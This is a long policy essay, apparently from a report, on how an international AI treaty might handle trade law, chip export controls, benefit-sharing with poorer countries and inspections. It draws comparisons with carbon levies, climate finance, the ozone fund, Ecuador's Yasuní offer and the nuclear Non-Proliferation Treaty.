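The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids members from treating imports worse than similar domestic goods or favouring one member's goods over another's. It also generally forbids export bans. Unless an exception applies, the EU levy must comply with the equal-treatment rules and the chip controls must comply with the export rule.

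Article XX's environmental exceptions let a government restrict trade to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or to conserve natural resources that can run out. In the second case, it must also restrict its own producers or consumers. In either case, it must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The climate convention repeats this test.

For example, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's purpose but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. It had in effect required other countries to adopt its own programme without considering their conditions, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States later accepted other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the judges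 upheld the revised rule.

The EU can defend its carbon border levy by noting that it also charges its own factories for carbon and gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad. Critics can reply that the levy gives no credit for other climate policies, such as efficiency standards or support for solar power. Russia began a WTO complaint against the levy in 2025, but no WTO ruling has settled the question.

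Article XXI, the security exception, is much broader. It lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including action on trade that supplies a military establishment and action taken during war or another emergency in international relations. China filed a complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for the WTO to judge.

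WTO panels have held that they can review a government's claim that security justifies a trade restriction. In 2019 a panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that judges could decide whether an emergency existed, but should leave a government wide freedom in how to respond. In 2022 another rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel. The United States appealed, which in practice blocked the ruling, because the WTO has had no working appeal court since 2019. A poorer country that won a case against the chip controls would probably face the same obstacle.

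### A test for protectionism

A rule can be legal and still favour the home industry, so the legal exceptions do not fully answer the charge of protectionism. Four questions help to distinguish a safeguard from protection. They also apply to an AI treaty, such as one that requires monitoring of large data centres everywhere and denies chips to countries that refuse it.

| Question | EU carbon levy | US chip controls | Chip rule in an AI treaty |
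|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the home industry equally? | Largely | No | Yes, if American and Chinese data centres face the same limits |
| Does it track the danger? | Mostly, by tonnes emitted | Partly, by chip performance but also by nationality | Yes, if it depends on computing power and use |
| Can an outsider comply and gain entry? | Yes, at a cost | Chinese companies mostly cannot; others may get a licence | Yes, if accepting inspection guarantees a licence |
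| Who keeps the proceeds? | Europe, unless the exporter's country charges for carbon | Mostly nobody, but Washington has sought a share of some sales | Chip companies, unless the treaty provides otherwise |

The levy holds up fairly well against the charge of protectionism, except in how its proceeds are used. Under a plan from December 2025, a quarter of the money that EU members collect would go into a fund for European producers at risk from foreign competition, according to MMTA, a metals trade association. The law reserves none of the money for the countries whose exporters lose sales. The levy would still discourage emissions and prevent leakage if the EU returned the money to poorer countries to help them clean up their factories, so keeping the money is hard to justify on climate grounds.

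Compliance can also be much harder for factories in poorer countries. A large Turkish steelmaker can afford a verifier, while a small Zimbabwean one may have to accept the default value and pay more than its emissions warrant. The rule allows both to report their actual emissions, but help with measurement would make that option more useful.

The chip controls restrict American companies' chip sales abroad but not their own use of chips. Nvidia has lost many Chinese sales and has lobbied against the controls, so the controls do not protect the American chip industry in the ordinary sense. They also reduce the foreign competition that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei faces at home. The American companies that benefit are those that build AI, because their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Containment is therefore a more accurate charge than protectionism.

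It may be unfair to fault the controls for not binding American users if the danger is that China's army will use the chips, since limiting a hospital in Ohio would not reduce that danger. But a government that defends the controls this way cannot also present them as a safeguard against superintelligence, because an unrestricted data centre in Texas would then be a threat too. The November rule's exemption for American customers in Brazil has the same weakness. It may make diversion to China less likely, but it does not stop the American customer from training a dangerous model.

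### A chip rule within an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes denying chips to countries outside an AI treaty. This would work much like today's export controls, and governments might start with the American lists of restricted countries. A treaty that adopted those lists would restrict Brazil because the United States worries about resale to China, even if Brazil had accepted every limit on training.

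A fairer rule would ignore the owner's nationality. If a Brazilian company and an American one each wanted 1,000 H100s in São Paulo, both would have to accept inspections and the ceiling on training. Each would then be entitled to a licence by a fixed date, and either could appeal against a refusal. American companies would have to follow the same procedure in Texas.

Equal rules could still protect the companies that are already ahead. A treaty might let existing data centres keep their chips without inspection, or require monitoring equipment that only one American company could make. It might also limit the number of new chips, which would let Nvidia charge more for each one. The extra profit would come partly from hospitals and universities in poorer countries, so the treaty would need to limit prices or tax that profit.

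The treaty's members would also need to justify refusing chips to outsiders. This would be easier than justifying the American controls, because outsiders would know how to join and members would accept the same limits themselves. GATT's security exception also covers action that governments take to meet their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. A Security Council resolution could therefore strengthen the legal case for the chip rule, but the United States and China could each veto it.

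## Paying poorer countries to accept limits: climate finance and AI benefit-sharing

A treaty that denies chips to outsiders pressures countries to join. Its members could also reward countries for joining. In climate talks, rich countries have been promising poorer ones money since 1992. In debates about AI, such rewards are usually called benefit-sharing, which means giving countries that accept limits a share of AI's gains, as money, compute or access.

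### Three reasons to pay

A government might pay another country to compensate it for something it gives up, to cover the extra cost of an alternative, or to persuade it to sign an agreement. The sums can be very different. Suppose an agreement would stop a country from developing a gas field. Compensating the country for lost exports would cost $1 billion. Covering the extra cost of building solar plants instead of gas plants for its own electricity would cost $200 million. Persuading it to sign would take only $50 million, because its government also worries about drought.

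Which countries receive the money may also depend on its purpose. Compensation should go to the countries that lose most, and help to those that cannot afford the alternative. An inducement goes to any country that could undermine the agreement by staying out, even if it is neither poor nor badly affected. Climate negotiators have mostly avoided saying which of these purposes their payments serve, partly because rich countries do not want to admit that they owe anything for past harm.

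### What rich countries promised and paid

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in poorer ones, and governments later extended the goal to 2025. The goal counts both public money and the private investment it attracts. Even by the donors' own accounting, the total was only $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, according to *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026). The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that the total reached $115.9 billion in 2022 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Donors first met the goal in 2022, two years late. In Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment said that the delay undermines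 trust.

At Baku in November 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on "all actors" to raise $1.3 trillion a year, the sum developing countries had asked for. India objected as soon as the chair declared the decision adopted. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, said the money was too little and too distant, called the document an "optical illusion", and complained that the chair had not let India speak before the decision was adopted.

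The new goal is also easier to reach than it looks. Development banks such as the World Bank lend with capital from both rich and poor members. The old goal counted only the developed countries' share of that lending, but the new one counts all of it. Based on figures in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*, this change alone would have added about $27 billion to the 2024 total.

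Governments agreed in 2022 to create a loss-and-damage fund for damage that happens whatever countries do to prepare. It is the closest thing to compensation in climate finance, although rich countries insisted that contributions be voluntary and imply no liability. Climate Funds Update (2026) counts about $661 million in pledges when the fund opened in 2023 and only $144 million in the next two years. By May 2026 donors had paid in $456 million of the $822 million pledged, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026).

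The fund made its first award in October 2026, provisionally setting aside $20 million for Nepal after floods killed more than 1,400 people. The award would cover about 0.4% of the $4.7 billion that Nepal's government thinks it needs to recover. The fund has received 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion (Arasu, 2026, *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*).

Climate finance looks likely to fall. Most donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and only five countries have announced new ones, of which the United Kingdom is the only large donor. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) puts the public money pledged for the rest of the decade at $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Governments can spend more than they pledge, and Germany, France and Japan may still announce plans, but the United States is not expected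 to.

COP31 did little to change this. The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries prepare for a hotter climate, had raised about $50 million there by 17 November, according to *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (Lee, 2026). Its annual target is $300 million, which it had missed three years running. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

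### How loans and relabelled aid inflate the total

In 2024, loans made up $68.5 billion of public climate finance and grants only $29.7 billion. The official total counts each loan at its full value. Suppose a donor lends Kenya $100 million for ten years at 2% interest when the market rate is 6%, and Kenya repays the principal at the end. The low rate is worth about $29 million to Kenya, but the donor reports $100 million. If the donor charged 6%, it would give nothing away and could still report $100 million. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* notes that 90% of the climate finance from multilateral institutions came as loans, and that only about a quarter of those loans had easier terms than the market offered.

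Donors also relabel ordinary aid. A government that spends $10 million on a rural road with better flood drains can mark climate as a "significant" aim of the project. Canada and New Zealand would report 30% of the cost, or $3 million, as climate finance, but other donors use higher percentages. Under the 1992 convention, climate finance was supposed to be "new and additional", yet much of the public money comes from foreign-aid budgets. A donor can therefore raise its climate total by moving aid from schools and clinics to climate projects.

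Kowalzig and colleagues tried to correct for both practices by counting only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift and only the part of each project that addressed climate change. By this count, donors' real effort in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most a third of the official total. Loans explain most of the difference. Governments never agreed on what counts as climate finance, so Kowalzig and colleagues do not accuse the OECD of miscounting.

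A loan can help the borrower more than it costs the donor. If private investors would charge Kenya 10%, a loan at 6% is useful even though it costs the lender nothing. Loans are a reasonable way to fund a solar plant, which earns money to repay them, but they make no sense as compensation, because a family that borrows to replace a house that washed away still has to pay for the new one.

The poorest countries also tend to receive little of the money. Low-income countries received only 7% of climate finance in 2023 and 2024, and the OECD reports that their total fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

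### The ozone fund

Governments had already run a much better scheme for the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year got a ten-year grace period. After governments tightened the rules, rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and poorer countries had until 2010.

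China and India stayed out at first despite the grace period. They expected to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes and did not want to pay foreign companies extra for substitutes. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries comply. It would have $160 million for its first three years and, as an inducement, up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

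The fund pays what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemical. For example, a refrigerator factory might need $1 million of new equipment and spend an extra $200,000 on chemicals while it adjusts, but save $150,000 through better efficiency. The fund would then pay $1.05 million. It does not cover lost sales or unrelated improvements to the factory.

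Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the committee that approves grants under the Montreal Protocol. If they have to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither can impose its terms on the other. Donors pay according to an agreed scale instead of each choosing a sum, and have contributed roughly $5 billion since 1991. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

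The fund was only one reason the protocol worked. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and rich countries expected large benefits for their own citizens, including fewer skin cancers. The grants also did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted, but without air samples nobody would have known about the rise.

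### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon where some Indigenous people live without outside contact. In return, he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Ecuador calculated that leaving the oil in the ground would keep 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, so it was asking for about $9 a tonne.

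The UN Development Programme managed the money, and donors could get a refund if Ecuador drilled. By August 2013 donors had paid in about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target. Correa cancelled the plan, and Ecuador started pumping the oil in 2016.

No country was obliged to contribute, and each could hope that others would. Germany had been the most likely large donor, but its development minister refused in 2010 to pay into the fund. He did not want to pay a country for not doing something, since every other oil producer could then ask for the same. Donors also had reason to doubt that the oil would stay in the ground, because Correa kept a drilling plan ready throughout. If Ecuador had drilled, a refund would have returned the donors' money, but the carbon would still have been emitted. And if Ecuador sold less oil, other producers could sell more.

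Even the price was uncertain. The original request was based on an estimate that the oil would earn about $7.2 billion, but Correa valued it at about $18 billion when he cancelled the plan. In 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling even though no foreign payment was on offer.

The ozone fund succeeded largely because donors had agreed to pay by a formula, recipients had agreed to stop using CFCs by a set date, and inspectors could check that factories had replaced their machines. Ecuador's promise was unenforceable, and contributions from donors were voluntary. The ozone fund was also cheap because CFCs were a small industry with good substitutes. Replacing oil costs far more than the fund's $5 billion.

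### What people have proposed for AI

In New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, the only proposal for a UN-backed AI fund with a definite sum. According to the South Centre, the fund would pay for skills, data and affordable compute to give each developing country a basic level of AI capacity. Contributions would be voluntary. At about $30,000 a chip, the whole sum would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI installed at one site in 2024, with nothing left for electricity or engineers.

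The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance want governments to invest in global public compute, but their list of demands does not include a price. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of chips, a smaller version of the same idea. These plans and Guterres's fund would all offer help without requiring countries to accept limits in return.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that countries with leading AI companies share the benefits of safe systems, while members accept common safety rules and prevent outsiders from undercutting those rules. A treaty could also go further than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which provides for shared computing facilities, by guaranteeing members the use of every approved model at a fixed price.

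Countries could also receive a share of AI profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to form a noticeable share of the world economy. In one illustrative version, a company would give nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, a company making $200 billion in profit would give away $0.8 billion, and one making $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion.

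### Pricing AI that nobody builds

Compensation for AI restraint would be even harder to calculate than compensation for Ecuador's oil. In Latham-Proença's model, a one-year delay costs low- and middle-income countries outside China $42.6 trillion, more than 300 times all the climate finance reported for 2024. If AI instead added 0.4% a year to their incomes, as in the IMF's scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, being a year behind would cost them about $90 billion a year, or $2.7 trillion over 30 years at today's incomes. A country like Bangladesh could even gain from a delay, if slower automation saved its garment factories. Nobody could later determine which estimate was right, because the AI would not exist.

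Payment for forgone AI would also invite false claims, because any government could announce plans for a frontier laboratory it never intended to build and ask for money to cancel them. Ecuador's claim was easier to check, since geologists could confirm that the country had oil.

The ozone fund's method is more promising where a substitute exists. If a treaty blocked a general model that a health ministry had planned to use for reading X-rays, a fund could pay the extra cost of building and testing a narrow tool, and an auditor could check the bills. The method would not work for tasks that narrow tools do badly, such as office work.

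Inducements would go mainly to countries that could train a dangerous model or host someone else's, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. A treaty would have little need to pay a country like Malawi, which could do neither. If bargaining alone decided who received the money, the poorest countries would probably miss out even more than they do in climate finance, so a treaty would need a separate budget to help them.

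### Who would pay, and whether they would keep paying

Governments sign treaties, but a few companies will receive most of the direct profits from AI. A fund that relied on governments would need legislatures to tax those companies or use other taxpayers' money. The Windfall Clause avoids this by asking the companies directly for a share of their profits, but only those that volunteer would pay. It also works poorly with limits on AI, because if a limit prevents companies from building the systems that would earn such profits, poorer countries get nothing. If those countries are counting on the money, they have a reason to want the limit lifted.

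A charge on permitted AI would avoid that problem. The Adaptation Fund receives 2% of the proceeds from one kind of carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol. This has raised $222 million, on top of $1.9 billion in pledges, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026). A treaty could charge for each licensed AI chip. A 3% charge on $100 billion of sales would raise the $3 billion that Guterres wants. Such income can still dry up, as the Adaptation Fund found when the price of those carbon credits collapsed around 2012.

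The United States would be the most important payer and has one of the worst records. In 2014 and 2023 it pledged a total of $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects. It had paid $2 billion by 2025, when it cancelled the rest. A poorer country that accepted AI limits in return for American money would give up something immediately but might wait years for a payment that a new president could cancel.

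Under the 1992 climate convention, poorer countries can do less if the money does not arrive. This rule would be a poor safeguard in an AI treaty. Malawi could not retaliate against a late payer by building a frontier model, and if India could, doing so might endanger everyone. Recipients would be safer if members paid several years of funding into a fund before the limits took effect.

### Sharing benefits without spreading the danger

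Some ways of sharing AI's benefits could defeat the purpose of a limit. If the proposed fund spent its $3 billion on chips and divided them among 100 countries, each would get about 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's training ceiling within weeks. Countries would have to keep the chips in monitored facilities, and a government might reasonably see that as aid conditional on inspections. The South Centre also wants states to mandate technology transfer in AI, which would be harmless for a crop-disease tool but risky for the methods behind frontier models.

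Access to approved systems avoids most of this, because the models would already have passed their safety tests. It would also be cheap, because the developer has already paid to develop the model and serving more people adds only the cost of running it. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could run a medium-sized open-weight model and answer nearly 2 billion questions a day, if each group of 16 chips handled 300,000. That is about one question every three days for each of the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Power and staff would cost extra.

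Access to AI services is also easier to check than cash. Hospital staff can tell the same day whether a service works, whereas Oxfam needed a long study to estimate what donors had actually given. A government could make providing access a condition of each company's licence, so that it would not depend on an annual foreign aid vote.

But donors could inflate the value of access, just as they inflate the value of loans. A million free subscriptions listed at $20 a month would appear in the accounts as $240 million a year, although they might cost the company much less. Under a mild cap, people could buy or download many of these models anyway, so the benefit would only be a lower price and a guaranteed supply.

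The guarantee of access might also fail. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models without notice, faster than any donor has cancelled a climate pledge. A promise of access is more credible than a promise of cash only if a country can keep using the model after a dispute with the supplier. For models safe enough to release openly, a treaty could give each member a copy to run on its own machines. For more capable models, members would need notice before any cutoff and at least two suppliers under different governments.

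The South Centre objects that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". A free model is no use to a clinic without electricity, and a ministry that cannot test a model may not notice when it gives bad advice. Some cash would still have to go to power lines, internet connections and trained staff. But auditors can check this spending, and the equipment keeps working if the donor withdraws its support.

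## Nuclear nonproliferation and climate equity as competing models for a bargain

Governments offered technology in return for restraint long before anyone proposed sharing AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, most countries were never to build nuclear weapons and were promised help with civil nuclear power, while five countries could keep their weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute modeled its proposed AI agency on the IAEA.

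### What each side promised

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Six of its eleven articles contain the exchange:

- Article I: states with nuclear weapons may not give them to anyone, or help a state without them to make them.
- Article II: states without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them.
- Article III: states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their civil nuclear material, and no member may sell them such material or specialised equipment unless inspections cover it.
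- Article IV: every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others should do so, with regard for "the developing areas of the world".
- Article V: members will share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply.
- Article VI: every member will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

Compliance is much easier to check for states without nuclear weapons than for states with them. An inspector can weigh the uranium at a research reactor in Ghana and compare it with the records. Article VI, which requires talks on disarmament, has no deadline, target or inspector, so a nuclear-weapon state can hold fruitless talks for decades and say it has complied. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring such talks to a conclusion, but it set no date.

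Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was written when some engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The nuclear-weapon states would provide the explosions to other countries, at a price that excluded research and development, so that those countries would not need their own devices. No country ever used the service. The pricing rule could still be useful for AI, because a company could charge poorer countries for running a model but not for training it. But a technology that looks valuable when a treaty promises it can turn out to be worthless, as Article V shows.

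### The cut-off of 1 January 1967

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. The cutoff was 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing to test.

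The cut-off also made the division permanent. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. Any amendment needs the votes of all five weapon states, which makes the cut-off even harder to change than the climate convention's Annex I.

Poorer countries disagreed about the treaty from the start. According to the IAEA's record, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it in the UN General Assembly in 1968. Argentina, Brazil, India and 13 African countries, including Malawi, were among the 21 that abstained.

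Drafters of an AI treaty would face a similar problem if they let some companies keep training above a ceiling. If the exemption covered every company that had passed the ceiling by 2028, ambitious companies would hurry to qualify. A date in the past would prevent the rush but give a few American and Chinese companies a permanent privilege. A ceiling that applied to everyone from the start would avoid both problems. Models already trained above it could stay in use, provided every member had access to them.

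### Few new nuclear states, but little disarmament

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, counts nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had secretly built and joined the treaty in 1991.

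The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection, and many other countries had neither the money nor the desire to build them. Still, inspections made it harder to build a bomb in secret, so every government could worry a little less about its neighbours.

The weapon states have done less well on disarmament. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because dismantling has slowed and all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

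States without weapons have kept their promise much better than the weapon states have kept theirs. One reason is that the promise also protects them from each other. Indonesia is safer if Malaysia has no bomb, whatever the United States does, so a country that left the treaty in protest would harm itself.

The states without nuclear weapons also gave up some of their bargaining power. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the weapon states no longer had to worry that it would lapse if they failed to disarm.

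The promise of civil technology has had mixed results. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common limits on nuclear sales and is strictest about equipment for making bomb material. Some poorer countries regard these limits as a breach of Article IV. The suppliers can reply that Article IV protects only peaceful uses, but they wrote the limits without the buyers.

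In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons, although other countries had given up such weapons to get the same trade. An AI agreement that made similar exceptions for its most powerful holdouts would give smaller countries reason to regret signing early.

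### Jaswant Singh's charge of nuclear apartheid

India tested five more devices in May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the nuclear weapon states could not call their own bombs a source of security and India's a danger, and asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

The inequality went beyond the five weapon states. American allies in Europe and Asia had no bombs but could count on American ones, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. Singh called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India also had two nuclear-armed neighbours, and he accused China of helping Pakistan build its bomb. In his view, the 1995 extension had made the unequal order permanent and left India no choice.

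His charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, but it could support either disarmament for all or nuclear weapons for all. India said it preferred disarmament and then built more bombs. Pakistan tested its own devices two weeks after India's tests, and by the same reasoning it was entitled to them. Equal rights to something dangerous can leave everyone less safe, so the argument works better as an objection to the privileges of the five recognized nuclear powers than as a reason for a sixth country to join them.

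Mithun MK similarly complains that an AI pause would freeze the existing hierarchy. If American officials say that frontier AI is vital to their country's security, they can expect Indian officials to say the same about India's. Deterrence is a plausible reason to build AI that an army can control, since a country might fear a rival that has it. The argument fails for a superintelligence that nobody controls, because building another would not deter the first.

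### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT review it every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports.

The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Both sides' complaints had some basis, since the attacks had hit sites under inspection and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties.

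The attacks on inspected sites in Iran matter for AI because inspection gives outsiders a list of sites, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let members destroy infrastructure in the worst cases. A government that had seen those attacks might want a firm promise that nobody would bomb its data centres while it complied.

The conference also went badly for disarmament. The five weapon states together removed most of the specific commitments from the draft, including a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. A proposal to make each weapon state answer questions about its own record in a separate session was also dropped. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa said in a joint statement with Ireland and New Zealand that they had expected more flexibility from the weapon states.

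The debate about AI concerned its use in controlling nuclear weapons, not frontier AI in general. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) compares successive drafts, one of which called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over the weapons. The next mentioned only discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Indonesia, Mexico and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, were among the supporters of some version of the human-control wording, while Russia called it unnecessary. Members adopted none of the drafts, so the conference reached no agreement on AI. The next conference is in 2031.

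### Comparing the two bargains

AI proposals resemble the nuclear and climate bargains in different ways. The table compares those bargains with two such proposals, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban and Amodei's plan to pace AI while keeping export controls.

| | Nuclear treaty | Climate agreements | AI ban for everyone | AI pacing with export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
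| What is limited? | Nuclear weapons | Greenhouse gas emissions | Large training runs and research into better methods | The speed of frontier development |
| Who keeps the dangerous thing? | Five recognised weapon states | Everyone still emits | Nobody may train above the ceiling | The leading companies, which keep training more slowly |
| What do others receive? | Civil technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Lighter duties, money and technology | Shared computing facilities and help with costs | Mainly the products that companies choose to sell |
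| Who checks compliance? | IAEA inspectors, mostly in states without weapons | Countries report, and experts review the reports | An international agency that monitors chips | Outside evaluators inside the companies |
| What happens to outsiders? | They lose most nuclear trade, though India won an exemption | Few penalties, though some exporters face carbon levies | They get no chips and may face sanctions or force | Some cannot buy advanced chips |

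The most important difference between the draft ban and the NPT is that the ban's training ceiling would apply to American and Chinese companies too. Decision-making would still be unequal, because the United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, much as the five weapon states can each veto changes to the NPT.

Pacing with export controls is closer to the nuclear bargain, and in some respects worse for poorer countries, because it offers them nothing like Article IV's right to technology or Article VI's promise that the inequality will end. But it does not require Kenya to renounce anything or admit inspectors. Amodei also wants an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments, which could include better terms.

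### Which bargain suits AI?

The nuclear model suits a danger that a single actor can cause. Nobody argues that Malawi should have nuclear weapons because it is poor or has never had any. The climate model's lighter duties for poorer countries make no sense for such a danger, since the result depends on the least careful actor. The NPT also shows that almost every government will accept intrusive inspections if it fears the alternative enough.

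But the NPT could allow five exceptions because a bomb can sit in a silo for decades until somebody orders its use. If the drafters of the AI ban are right, building a superintelligence is itself dangerous, and no government could safely keep one in reserve. Exempting five builders would then leave most of the danger, so copying the nuclear compromise would defeat the purpose of the ban as well as being unfair.

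The compromise works better against criminal misuse, where it is safer to let only a few vetted organisations hold a model. Singh's objection would then apply fully, because those organisations would gain an advantage over everyone else.

The climate model suits a technology that everyone wants to use. Hospitals need electricity and may soon need general AI, but they don't need nuclear weapons. Climate agreements let people keep using energy while they find cleaner sources. These agreements also work slowly and leave time to recover from missed targets. Thirty-four years after the first climate treaty, carbon dioxide emissions are at a record high, but governments can still try to reduce them. If a government missed its AI target as badly, and the worst fears about superintelligence were correct, nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

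CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who says limits on AI could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One obstacle is that AI companies already have customers in nearly every country, whereas in 1968 no company hoped to sell atomic bombs to the public.

### Separating civil and dangerous uses

Article IV works only if inspectors can tell a power programme from a weapons programme. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either, and reaching 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%. However, an inspector can measure the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample, and a country can run a power station on imported fuel without owning a centrifuge.

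No single measurement does this for AI, so the answer depends on the use:

- Running and training: a clinic's equipment is too small to train a dangerous model, but a large data centre could switch to training or run thousands of copies of a model to do AI research.
- Narrow tools: most are harmless, but a program that designs proteins might help with both medicines and toxins.
- Cybersecurity: finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding it to exploit it. A supplier can check only who is asking and whose system they want to test.
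- Downloaded models: a company can make its model refuse dangerous requests, but users who have the files can train it to stop refusing.

The most reliable separation is therefore to let people use a model without giving them its files. Russia similarly supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station and takes the used fuel back. Iran gets electricity without making its own fuel, but depends on Russia to supply it.

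The IAEA has a partial remedy for this dependence. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of reactor fuel material in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power station for about three years. A member that follows the inspection rules can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A similar reserve for AI could hold spare chips and approved models from several suppliers for hospitals that lose access to a foreign AI service, as customers did in June 2026.

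### Tlatelolco: limits that Latin American states wrote

In the NPT, powerful states ask weaker ones to accept limits. The Treaty of Tlatelolco shows that weaker states can also write the limits themselves. It banned nuclear weapons from Latin America, and the region's governments opened it for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed Latin American governments that a nuclear war could start in the Caribbean over weapons none of them had built. In April 1963, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico proposed a regional ban on nuclear weapons, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations. Members promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let other countries station them on their territory. Anduiza (2026) recounts in *Latin America's Long Game* that more than 20 countries signed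 at first and that every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined.

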